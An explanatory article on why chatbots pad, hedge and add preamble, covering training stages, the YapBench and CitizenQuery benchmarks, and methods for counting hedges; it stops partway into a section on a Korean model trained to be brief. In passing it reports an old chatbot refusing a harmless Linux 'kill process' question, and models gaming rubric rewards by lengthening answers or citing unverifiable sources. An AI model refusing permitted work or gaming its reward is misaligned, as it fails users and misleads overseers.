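# Verbosity, hedging and preamble in chatbot answers: how they vary with training and what they signal

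## Length, hedging and preamble defined, and how a chatbot is trained

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often write more than a question calls for. They open with a pleasantry, soften the answer, and add warnings or side facts. The extra text takes time to read and computing time to generate, and readers need to know whether a word like "probably" signals real doubt. Researchers have therefore started to count these habits and to look for their causes in how companies train the models.

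An invented example shows the parts. A user asks, "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" and gets this reply:

> Great question! Boiling an egg is a simple skill, but the timing matters. Ten minutes in boiling water will probably give you a firm yolk. I am an AI and cannot check whether your eggs are safe to eat. Eggs are also a good source of protein, and older eggs tend to peel more easily than fresh ones.

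The reply runs to 58 words, and two of them, "ten minutes", would have done.

| Part | Where it is in the reply |
|---|---|
| Preamble | "Great question! Boiling an egg is a simple skill, but the timing matters." |
| Answer | "Ten minutes in boiling water" |
| Hedge | "probably" |
| Disclaimer | "I am an AI and cannot check whether your eggs are safe to eat." |
| Surplus detail | The sentence about protein and peeling |

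"Tend to" in the last sentence is also a hedge, but on a claim the user never asked about. A count of hedges here would give two, though only one bears on the answer.

### Length, verbosity and preamble

Length is the number of words, characters or tokens in a text. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. Verbosity is text beyond what a correct, clear and sufficient answer needs, such as most of the egg reply. A long text isn't necessarily verbose, and a three-page proof may contain no verbosity. Length is much easier to measure, because measuring verbosity requires someone to decide first what the answer needs.

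Length bias is an evaluator's tendency to favour the longer of two equally good answers. *BiasReducer* (2026), a paper on correcting automatic graders, also counts a preference for shorter answers as length bias. It lists verbosity bias separately, as a preference for needlessly detailed or repetitive answers.

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice treated conversation as a cooperative activity with maxims that speakers normally follow. Two of them set a standard for how much to say. Speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more. Grice compares this to mending a car. If I need four screws, I expect my helper to hand me four, not two or six.

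Grice had doubts about the maxim against saying too much because, he wrote, overinforming someone may only waste time. But he also saw that it could mislead, because a hearer may assume that the speaker had some reason for including the excess. A reader of the egg reply, for example, could wonder whether something is wrong with the eggs. Grice put "be brief" under a different heading, manner, which concerns how a speaker says something. So an answer can be too long because it contains facts nobody needs (the protein) or because it uses more words than it needs for the facts it does contain.

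His standard also depends on the purpose of the exchange. The remark about peeling is unnecessary for this user but might be welcome to someone about to peel thirty eggs.

Preamble is text before the first sentence that bears on the question. It can look a lot like a useful restatement of the question. If a user asks how long eggs last, opening with "Raw eggs in the fridge" specifies which eggs the answer covers, whereas "Great question!" can be cut without losing information.

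### Hedges and disclaimers

In *Hedges* (1973), the linguist George Lakoff used the word for terms "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". He was studying categories with blurred edges, and treated membership as a degree between 0 and 1, so that a robin is fully a bird and a penguin less so. Hedges reveal these degrees. "A robin is sort of a bird" is false, since a robin simply is one, while "a chicken is sort of a bird" is true or close to it. Lakoff's list includes "very" and "technically", so his sense of the word is much broader than what people now mean when they complain that a chatbot hedges.

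Present usage is closer to that of Ken Hyland, who studied academic prose. *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (2005) defines a hedge as indicating either a lack of commitment to the truth of a claim or a wish not to express that commitment categorically. Under the second half of this definition, a writer can be sure of a claim and still hedge it.

Hyland's counts show how much hedging depends on the kind of text. In 56 research articles from eight disciplines, he found 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words overall, with 20.0 in marketing and 8.2 in electrical engineering. When he compared articles with university textbooks in the same three disciplines, hedges were almost three times as common in the articles. This is partly because textbooks mostly present settled facts and partly because their writers don't have to persuade sceptical experts. A chatbot's hedge rate is therefore hard to interpret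 without knowing what kind of text it was writing.

A disclaimer states the speaker's limits or a risk, without changing the strength of a particular claim. A quick way to tell it from a hedge is to delete the phrase. Deleting "probably" from the egg reply makes the ten-minute claim definite, while deleting the sentence about being an AI leaves the claim exactly as strong as it was. A phrase can also be both a disclaimer and a preamble, as "As an AI language model..." is at the start of a reply. Nathan Lambert (2025) lists it among the common phrases of early chat models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

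A hedge can belong in an answer rather than being padding. Grice describes a speaker who cannot be as informative as the exchange requires without going beyond the evidence. One option is to give the information with a hedge that marks it as uncertain.

### From base model to chat model

A chatbot begins as a base model, which developers have trained only to continue text. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" and go on listing questions. Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, or chat model. The classic recipe is the one OpenAI used in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

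It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developers collect example answers, on the order of 10,000 in the classic recipe, and train the model to predict them token by token. The model learns what the examples have in common, including how they open and how long they run. People wrote most of the early examples, but according to Lambert, stronger models now generate most of the examples used. One chatbot's mannerisms can therefore pass to another before anyone has compared two answers.

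Some direct evidence suggests that style enters during SFT. *Ministral 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of models from the French company Mistral, describes an attempt to add more long worked reasoning to the SFT examples. Scores on science and mathematics tests improved, but the model also showed "excessive reflection" and internal monologue that did not suit a general chat model. Later training doesn't always lengthen answers. In *DeReason* (2026), a study of training on reasoning problems, the model was verbose after SFT, and reinforcement learning then cut its high-scoring answers from about 4,200 tokens to 3,000.

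The developers then gather preference data. An evaluator, either a person or a language model (an "LLM judge"), reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that longer answers are preferred more often than they should be. The skew can be tiny, though. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

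LLM judges can add their own bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of such judges in several languages, looked at pairs of answers that people had called a tie but the judge had not. The judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, whereas a judge indifferent to length would pick it about half the time. The preference varied considerably by model, and two of the smaller judges favoured long answers slightly less than people did. Preamble can also affect these judgements, since Lambert notes that the beginning of an answer can have an outsized effect on which one an evaluator prefers.

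Evaluators cannot read every answer a model produces in training, so developers train a reward model to stand in for them. The reward model gives each answer a single score, and it learns to score the preferred answer in each pair above the rejected one. If length helps predict which answer is preferred, the reward model can learn to use it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested this on school mathematics, where padding a correct answer need not make it wrong. An older reward model gave the padded answers higher scores. Some newer ones overcorrected and gave them lower scores.

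Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes last in the classic recipe. The model writes answers to fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model drifts from its starting point:

training reward = reward model's score − λ × distance from the starting model

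Here λ sets how heavily drift from the starting model is penalised. The starting model is usually the one that came out of SFT, so the penalty tends to preserve its style, while the score pushes training towards answers the reward model scores highly. If the score has enough influence, a small skew in the data can become a large one in the answers, and *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work that found this for length. According to Lambert, RLHF lengthens answers because average users often like longer, more complete ones, and the model learns to match the average.

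Training recipes have become more complicated since 2022. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the preference pairs, which is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Others score answers against a rubric, a checklist of things a good answer should do. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed one such run in which answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more of the rubric items that require something to be present, but did no better on those that require something to be absent. This is a correlation, but rewarding answers for what they include clearly creates an incentive to write more. Even after training, a company can change a chatbot's manner through the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message.

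*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compared models at each training stage on a different habit, citing sources that nobody can verify. The odds of this were about 10 times those of the base model after SFT and about 17 times after either DPO or RLHF, so most of the rise happened before any preference training. Length and hedging may behave differently, but the result is a good reason not to attribute every difference between a chat model and a base model to RLHF.

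### Three explanations and what each predicts

One explanation is that evaluators reward the habit. If so, longer answers should get higher rewards however difficult or risky the question is, and chatbots should pad their answers to the egg question like any other.

Another explanation is that the habit comes from safety tuning, the examples and labelling rules that teach a model to refuse or to warn. If so, the extra text should change when the company changes its policy, and it should appear mostly on topics that are risky or only look risky. Lambert reproduces a reply typical of 2023 to a user who asks how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program). The chatbot refuses on ethical grounds, recommends some documentation, and then warns about data loss.

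Lambert thinks it is inaccurate to blame RLHF itself for such replies, and points to developers' data guidelines and to deployment settings such as the system prompt. The safety explanation is therefore harder to separate from the first one than it looks, because an annotator who follows a rule to prefer the cautious answer is also rewarding disclaimers. Telling the two explanations apart requires looking at where the extra text appears and when it goes away.

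The remaining explanation is that padding and hedging reflect the model's own uncertainty. If so, they should be more common on questions the model gets wrong. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a clinical study, offers some early evidence against a close link between caution and error. It split medical cases by prompt length, a rough measure of complexity. Failures rose sharply on the longer cases, while cautious responses such as declining to answer or referring the patient onward stayed rare. However, the study counted only responses that were cautious as a whole, so a model could still have hedged more within its answers.

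Testing the three against each other takes care, because hard questions often need longer answers, and medical questions are often both hard and risky. The clearest comparison uses only questions with one-line answers, such as how long to boil an egg, whether to take ibuprofen with food, or who was mayor of a particular small town in 1911.

| Explanation | Easy and harmless (the egg) | Easy but risky (ibuprofen) | Hard but harmless (the mayor) |
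|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators reward the habit | Extra text | Extra text | Extra text |
| Safety tuning puts it there | Little | Extra text | Little |
| It shows uncertainty | Little | Little | Extra text |

Length, hedging and preamble need not share a cause, and more than one explanation can be true. Safety and uncertainty are both poor explanations for "Great question!", which contains no warning and expresses no doubt. Evaluators' preferences may not explain it either. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, preferred answers were slightly longer than rejected ones, but polite phrases were about equally common in both.

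## How far 76 chatbots overshoot a short answer

Verbosity is easy to measure when a question has a one-word answer, because nearly everything else in the reply is surplus. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a test called YapBench. The test pairs each of 304 English prompts that call for very short replies with a minimal sufficient answer, which is the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user. It then measures how much longer each model's reply is than that answer.

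| Category | Prompts | Example | Minimal sufficient answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear input | 60 | :):):) | Could you clarify your question? |
| Single facts | 126 | Who wrote 1984? | George Orwell |
| One-line code | 118 | Count lines in file.txt using wc | wc -l file.txt |

The unclear inputs also include keyboard mashing, bare numbers, and openers like "help" or "it doesn't work". A short request to clarify is usually enough, or "You're welcome." if the input is "thanks".

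Many models wrote far more. Given only "42", Gemini 3 Flash covered *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the atomic number of molybdenum, the baseball player Jackie Robinson and a Spider-Man film. Asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek-V3.2 began "That's an excellent question!" and recounted the history up to the 1945 Nobel Prize. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered only "Jupiter" when asked which planet is the largest.

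### From characters to an index

The score for one reply, the YapScore, is the number of characters beyond the minimal answer:

YapScore = max(0, L − B)

L is the length of the reply and B the length of the minimal answer. A reply shorter than the minimal answer scores 0, so it can't offset an overlong reply to another prompt.

The minimal answer for the freezing point of water in Celsius is "0", a single character. One reply gives the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, specifies standard pressure, and adds that impurities can shift the freezing point slightly. It has 147 characters, so it scores 147 − 1 = 146. Elsewhere in the paper, the minimal answer to almost the same question is "0°C", which would make the score 144. The difference is trivial, but it shows that even a question this simple has no single minimal answer.

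Borisov and colleagues take each model's median score in each category and average the three medians to get its YapIndex. For OpenAI's GPT-5, this is (272.5 + 8.5 + 21) / 3 = 100.7. No other model came as close to the minimal answer on facts, yet GPT-5 typically overshot by more than 270 characters when the input was unclear. Other models reach an index of about 100 by quite different routes:

| Model | Unclear input | Single facts | One-line code | YapIndex |
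|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 27 | 263 | 4 | 98 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.5 | 41.5 | 219.5 | 105.2 |

The index, which puts Grok 4.1 Fast slightly ahead of GPT-5, is a poor guide for choosing a model to give brief answers to factual questions.

### Differences between models

The ranking has 76 entries for 62 models because Borisov and colleagues tested 14 of them twice, with a reasoning mode on and off. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest index, 22.7. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.AI, had the highest, 1,427, which is about 63 times higher than the lowest. For 50 of the 76 entries, one-line code was the category with the most excess, often because the model put headings and explanations around a command.

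Models from one developer can differ almost as widely. Z.AI's GLM-4.7 ranked fourth, with an index of 66.3, while its GLM-4.5 came last. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has an index of 97, and its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 has 333. Most of that gap comes from code, where the medians are 23 and 643.5 characters. On unclear input the two are close (217.5 and 231). Smaller models aren't always wordier, though. GPT-4.1 mini scored 75.7, and the full GPT-4.1 scored 168.

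Newer models were slightly wordier on the whole. Among the 57 entries with a known release date, the correlation between date and index was r = 0.21, so release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the index. If there were no trend, a correlation at least this far from zero would still turn up more than one time in ten in a sample this size.

OpenAI's main series doesn't follow a straight line either. The index rose from 22.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 51.2 for GPT-4 and 252.5 for GPT-4 Turbo, then fell to 167.2 for GPT-4o and 100.7 for GPT-5. GPT-4 Turbo typically added 616 characters to a line of code, compared with 21 for GPT-5.

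YapBench's published scores end with models from late 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* describes GPT-5.2 as generally less verbose than GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and its index score is lower, at 86.8 against 100.7 and 111.8 respectively. But the margins of error overlap, and on single-fact questions GPT-5.2 overshot by 49.5 characters, compared with 8.5 for GPT-5. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that OpenAI has since described this newer model as more concise by default and suggested that developers revisit prompts that tell it to be concise.

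Reasoning modes, in which a model writes out its working before the answer, made little difference to most models. Borisov and colleagues scored only the answer, and ten of the 14 models tested with reasoning both on and off differed by less than 16 characters. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite became much briefer (426 to 215 characters, and 476 to 281), and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite somewhat briefer. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus became much wordier, rising from 267 to 800.

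Questions about capital cities and Git commands are as easy and harmless as the egg question, so here too only the evaluator explanation predicts much extra text. For both facts and code, every chatbot's median answer was longer than the minimal one. Borisov and colleagues find this consistent with evaluators who favour longer answers, and I think that is the most natural of the three explanations for padding. But they compared finished products, so they can't separate the effect of preference data from that of long example answers in SFT.

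A general tendency toward long answers also doesn't easily explain some models' padding. Grok 4, for example, typically overshot by 248 characters on factual questions but by only 2 on coding questions. The large changes between successive GLM and GPT models suggest that developers can remove much of the padding.

### What to count

Borisov and colleagues count characters because different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. They leave out the symbols that produce bold text and headings. Characters are a fair measure of how much a person has to read, but companies charge developers by the token, so the paper measures cost separately with YapTax, which multiplies the surplus tokens by each model's price and gives the average for 1,000 prompts.

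Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most expensive at $2.71 per 1,000 prompts, using prices from the end of 2025. GPT-4 had the third-lowest index but the ninth-highest YapTax, $1.39, because its tokens were expensive. The cost figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 look doubtful because they are identical to four decimal places with and without reasoning, although its character scores differ.

Hidden reasoning can be much longer than the answer a user sees. When Borisov and colleagues sent "1" to Olmo 3.1, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, it wrote more than 400 words of reasoning and then replied, "How can I help you? Ask me anything!" They excluded reasoning when the service returned it separately. Any reasoning that a service mixed into the reply would have counted as surplus, which could explain some of the highest scores.

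Other organisations use "verbosity" to mean something else. On its page for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis lists 110 million output tokens under that heading. This is the model's total output on a set of demanding tests, with no allowance for how much text the tasks required. Longer output on hard tasks may be useful. In data from the research group Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output on a set of competition mathematics problems was 2.4 times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and its score rose from 8% to 22%. Artificial Analysis also ranks models on their use of filler and on whether they put the answer first, which is closer to what people usually mean when they complain about verbosity.

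The choice between median and mean matters because a few replies can be very long. *BenchOverflow*, a test of prompts that provoke excessive output, found long tails of this kind across nine models. If a model overshoots five prompts by 0, 5, 10, 400 and 900 characters, its median overshoot is 10 and its mean is 263. The median better describes a typical reply, but the mean, which YapTax uses, is better for estimating a bill.

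Medians from a limited set of prompts can also be unstable. To estimate the uncertainty, Borisov and colleagues redrew their prompts at random 1,000 times, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the index each time. GLM-4.7's index was 66.3 ± 40.8, so with a different selection of similar prompts, it could plausibly have ranked anywhere from second to about fifteenth.

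They sent no system prompt, so the scores describe the models as programmers access them, which may differ from what people see in an app. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o uses more bold text and emoji than the version for programmers. A system prompt can also shorten replies. In *BenchOverflow*, a fixed reminder to be concise reduced the number of extremely long outputs for several kinds of prompt. It is also hard to guarantee that a model receives no system prompt. Olmo's reasoning about "1" repeatedly cites system prompt instructions, so either the service added a default prompt or the model made the instructions up.

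### When the shortest answer isn't the best

Borisov and colleagues wrote the minimal answers themselves and shortened them through internal review. They revised or removed prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing. This makes the scores easier to reproduce, but the remaining prompts are the ones where a short answer is least controversial, and they are not a sample of what people ask.

The standard also penalizes answers that few users would call verbose. "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." is 50 characters long, so it scores 43 against the minimal answer "Jupiter". Seventeen of the 76 entries have a median between 38 and 51 on single-fact questions, about what one would expect from a model that answers in one plain sentence. A score in the hundreds is much stronger evidence of padding, because no reasonable change to the minimal answer would remove the excess.

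Sometimes an answer needs extra text to be clear. When asked for the largest desert in the world, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that low precipitation, not heat, defines a desert. Many people expect the Sahara, so "Antarctica" alone would look like a mistake to them. Gemini then listed the three largest deserts, which is harder to justify.

YapBench doesn't check whether replies are correct, on the grounds that almost any chat model can answer these prompts. A wrong one-word answer could get a perfect score. The extra text can also contain errors. Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet, with a diameter of 4,879 km, but then contradicted its own figures by saying that Pluto, at 2,377 km, is larger.

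Cutting characters can also make a text harder to read. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) compared writing by nine recent models with human writing. All nine used more rare word sequences, and most used more stacked nouns (as in "server memory allocation error report") and put related words further apart in conversation. The researchers suspect that training for mathematics, code and reasoning favours dense text over text that communicates well. When they trained a model with a penalty on length, its language moved away from human patterns. They showed this in only one model, but it is a good reason not to aim for the lowest possible character count.

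YapBench can currently identify models that write too much, but not those that write too little. Borisov and colleagues plan to add prompts where detail is useful, such as requests for step-by-step instructions, so that the test doesn't reward models for being too brief.

### Longer questions about government services

A question about benefits or tax usually needs a paragraph. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on such questions for the Open Data Institute, a research organisation in London. They used a language model to write 22,066 questions and reference answers from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the British government's website, with posts from Reddit and other forums as a guide to how people phrase things. They tested seven models on 7,355 of the questions and the four ChatGPT models on 500.

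Majithia and colleagues counted claims instead of characters. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each reply and each reference answer into single statements, and the difference was the verbosity score:

ΔK = claims in the reply − facts in the reference answer

If the reference answer contains four facts and the reply makes nine claims, ΔK is 5. "Great question!" makes no claim, so it adds nothing to ΔK, whereas YapBench would count every letter. The model split text more finely than a person did, typically producing two or three more items. Majithia and colleagues argue that these extra items cancel out because they occur in both the reference and the reply, but they would cancel out only if the model over-split long replies no more than short ones.

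All 11 models made more claims than the reference answers contained, from 5.4 more for Gemini 3 Flash to 16.6 more for Claude Haiku 4.5. Ten of the 11 also have clear counterparts in YapBench:

| Model | YapIndex (characters) | Extra claims on government questions |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 84.3 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o | 167.2 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 168.0 | 7.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 199.7 | 11.8 |
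| Llama 3.3 70B | 312.8 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 315.7 | 8.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 333.2 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 339.3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 725.3 | 6.6 |

The two measures rank the models differently. GPT-5.2 was among the briefest models on YapBench and among the wordiest on government questions, and Qwen3-32B was the reverse. The rank correlation across the ten models is about −0.55. Ten models are too few to show that the order really reverses, but the result casts doubt on whether the length of a model's answers to one-word questions predicts how much it will write when someone asks for advice.

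Wordier replies weren't necessarily less accurate. Majithia and colleagues scored accuracy with a measure that combines precision, the share of a reply's claims that the reference answer supports, with recall, the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer. They cap recall at 1 and take the harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most verbose model and also had the highest average score, 0.87. Since recall can't exceed 1, that score requires average precision of at least 0.77. This means that, on average, more than three quarters of the claims in a Haiku reply counted as supported, even though the reply made many more claims than the reference answer. Either Haiku often repeated the same facts in different words, or Llama 3.1 8B, which also did the checking, was lenient. The researchers found repetition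 in the longest replies, along with tables and loosely related information.

The Open Data Institute made stronger claims in its public statement, saying that very verbose answers "swamp people with unrelated information" and that accuracy dropped when researchers forced models to be more concise. Nobody tested whether readers felt swamped. For the paper's comparison, the researchers gave each model three example questions with answers and ran the test again, but did not force it to be concise.

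With the examples, six of the 11 models made fewer extra claims, and five of those six became less accurate, with scores falling by 0.006 to 0.045. The sixth, GPT-5.2, became more accurate. Of the five models that wrote more, all but o3 also became more accurate. So some models did trade accuracy for brevity under this prompt, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if someone simply asked for a shorter answer. A score that rewards covering every reference fact will also tend to fall when a model leaves some out, even if everything it writes is true.

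The British government has tested GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot built specifically for these questions. In two public pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions, and participants described the answers as clear and concise, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). The service was reporting on its own product, and users' impressions don't measure how many claims an answer contains. Still, they suggest that a chatbot built for questions about government services can give short answers, whatever the underlying model does by default.

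## Counting hedges and warnings, and a Korean model that stopped giving them

Hedges are harder to count than characters because researchers have to decide which words qualify and then find them. They use word lists, classifiers trained on labelled text, and LLM judges. All three methods make mistakes, and if they make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, they can distort a comparison of the two.

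### A word list and its rules

A word list is the cheapest method. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used one to measure how confidently four chat models justified their moral verdicts. The models read 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and explained each verdict in a paragraph. The hedge list has twelve entries:

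- `seem*`, `appear*`
- might, could, may
- perhaps, possibly, maybe, probably, likely
- unclear, uncertain

A separate list has seven words that express confidence, such as "clearly" and "definitely". The score combines the two:

net stance = (confidence words − hedges) / total words × 100

The program that applies the lists ignores capitalization. It matches only whole words, so "maybe" doesn't count as "may". The asterisk stands for any ending, so `seem*` matches "seems" and "seemingly". A negation filter drops a match if "not", "no", "never", "neither", "nor" or "n't" occurs in the three words before it, which keeps "not clearly" from counting as confidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left out explanations of fewer than 20 words because a single word can greatly change a short text's score.

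Here is an invented reply to someone whose tomato plants have turned black:

> You planted the tomatoes in May, as soon as you could dig the soil. Frost probably blackened the leaves. If there is no frost, they may recover. I suspect the roots are still alive.

| Word | Counted by the rules | Really a hedge | Reason for the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Yes | No | It is the month |
| could | Yes | No | It means "were able to" |
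| appearance | Yes | No | The wildcard in `appear*` matches the noun |
| probably | Yes | Yes | |
| may | No | Yes | "No" is three words earlier, so the filter drops it |
| suspect | No | Yes | It isn't on the list |

The rules find four hedges and a careful reader finds three, but only "probably" is in both counts. The rules therefore have a precision of one in four and a recall of one in three. Most replies would contain fewer phrases that the rules get wrong than this one, but the example shows why similar totals are weak evidence that a detector works.

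A case-sensitive program would not count the month "May" as a hedge, but it would also miss "Perhaps" at the start of a sentence unless someone added the capitalised form.

Hedge rates from different papers are rarely comparable because the papers count different words. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, uses a list of 57 words with no wildcards or negation filter. If capitals are ignored, that list also finds four hedges in the tomato reply, but it counts "may recover" and not "appearance". *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, counts "typically" and "generally", which van Nuenen and Sachdeva leave out. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), a study of clinical notes, compiled 536 terms. Its reviewers judged that 46 of them, including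 "definitely", make a text more certain, and that 104 make no difference.

Modal verbs such as "could" and "may" are especially hard to count as hedges because they have several common meanings. Henning, Macher and colleagues (*MIST*, 2022) labelled 3,737 modal verbs in scientific papers by function, sometimes giving a verb more than one label. Only a third of the labels on "could" (206 of 619) marked speculation. Most of the others marked what something is capable of or what a person can do with it.

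How often "may" expresses uncertainty also depends on the type of text. Başar, Matusevych and colleagues (2026), in *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models*, cite counts in which it does so 83% of the time in mostly written American English, but 44% of the time in recordings of mothers playing with small children, where "may" is often about permission.

Reading words in context helps show whether they belong in a count of hedges. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva considered adding "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" to their list, but none of the 200 uses they checked was a hedge. "Your reaction is reasonable" gives a verdict, whereas "this seems reasonable" softens one. These words occurred 0.16 to 0.43 times per 100 words. The largest effect they found from rewording a dilemma was only 0.082 markers per 100 words, or about one in 1,200 words, so a badly chosen word on the list could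 easily hide it.

Comparisons between people and models need care. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) tested a word-based detector for a different habit, in which writers correct a phrase they have just used. Its precision was 0.82 on text from models but 0.17 on text from people, who mostly used the same words for ordinary contrasts. The figure for models comes from only 26 passages, but the gap is large.

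### Classifiers and LLM judges

A longer list can still miss hedges that are worded in new ways. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, wrote hedged and second-hand claims that an existing list missed, then added forty terms to catch them. Recall on those sentences rose from 25% to 92%, but it was 14% on similar sentences that Kwon wrote afterwards. English has fairly few ways to say "not", but people can always find another way to express doubt, such as "my sense is".

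A language model can recognise hedging phrases that aren't on a word list. Kwon gave Claude Haiku 4.5 single sentences, asked whether each one contained a hedge, and required it to quote the hedging words. Kwon's program discarded the answer if the quoted words weren't in the sentence. On 200 sentences with expert labels, the model had a recall of 0.79, compared with 0.62 for the word list. Precision was almost the same (0.96 for the model and 0.97 for the list).

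A classifier trained on labelled examples can do better than a general model when the text it labels is similar to those examples. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using transcripts of people retelling a Roadrunner cartoon from memory. BERT, a small language model suited to labelling text, was trained for the task and had an F1 score of 0.91. GPT-4o, which was given three examples, scored 0.71. It found most of the hedges but also marked many words that weren't hedges.

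Newer models would probably narrow that gap. But hedges in these stories included "like", "just" and "thing", and part of the difficulty was that three examples can't convey a definition that broad. A classifier trained on the casual speech of cartoon stories could instead struggle to recognize hedges in a chatbot's investment advice.

LLM judges can also rate how certain a whole text sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini two versions of a claim and asked which sounded more certain. They ran every pair in both orders and treated contradictory answers as a tie. They also collected ratings of 240 pairs from 129 people, who agreed with each other only weakly (an alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge did at least as well as a typical person: its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating,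 while a typical person's had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of the others.

An LLM judge's accuracy on one task is a poor guide to how accurate LLM judges will be on another. One of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's judges decided whether a model had rechecked its reasoning, and it matched human labels 89% of the time. Another sorted free-form advice by whom the advice blamed, and it matched two human raters only 48% and 56% of the time. It labeled 40% of the answers "no verdict", while the human raters gave that label to 15% to 19%. The researchers suspect that it mistook hedged advice for a refusal to give a verdict.

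### Checking a detector against people

To validate any of these methods, researchers need human labels for a sample of the text they plan to measure. At least two people should label it independently, without seeing the detector's output. The sample should include answers from every model in the comparison and exclude any used to write the word list, train the classifier or adjust the judge's prompt.

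Agreement between annotators also gives a realistic target for automatic classifiers. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), individual annotators matched the agreed category for 87% of English answers and 79% of Mandarin ones. The study's classifiers did almost as well.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the human-labelled sample to estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the same as recall. Specificity is the share of answers without the feature that the judge correctly leaves unmarked. Together they determine what the judge will report:

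observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and the true share of answers with a warning falls from 60% to 10%. The share measured using the judge will fall from 52% to 17%, a drop of 35 points instead of 50.

Researchers can invert the formula to recover the true shares, but only if they know how accurate the judge is on each model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that applying the same correction to two models can rank them in the wrong order. Even correct shares don't show whether the hedges fall on the incorrect answers, which is a question of calibration.

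### Hedges per answer and hedges per 100 words

Even a perfect detector leaves a choice about what to divide by.

| Answer | Words | Hedges | Hedges per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 200 | 4 | 2 |

B has more hedges, but A has more per 100 words. The count is the number of hedges a reader will meet, and the rate measures how densely the writer uses them. Cutting padding can raise the rate. If B lost 100 words that contained no hedges, its rate would double to 4. Short replies can also have very high rates. The egg reply has one hedge from van Nuenen and Sachdeva's list in 58 words, a rate of 1.7, while "Ten minutes, probably" has one in three words, a rate of 33.

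With warnings, the main question is often whether an answer contains one at all, and this depends heavily on length. Suppose that each sentence has an independent 5% chance of containing a warning. The chance that an answer of n sentences contains at least one is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This gives 10% for two sentences and 68% for 22, with the same rate per sentence. The share of answers with a warning can therefore fall sharply just because answers become shorter. Real sentences aren't independent, though, and a model might add one warning at the end of every answer regardless of length.

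### A model trained to be brief

In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to give short, plain answers in Korean. The median answer fell from 22 sentences to two. The paper calls the original model "base", but "starting model" is a better name because it already answered questions as an assistant.

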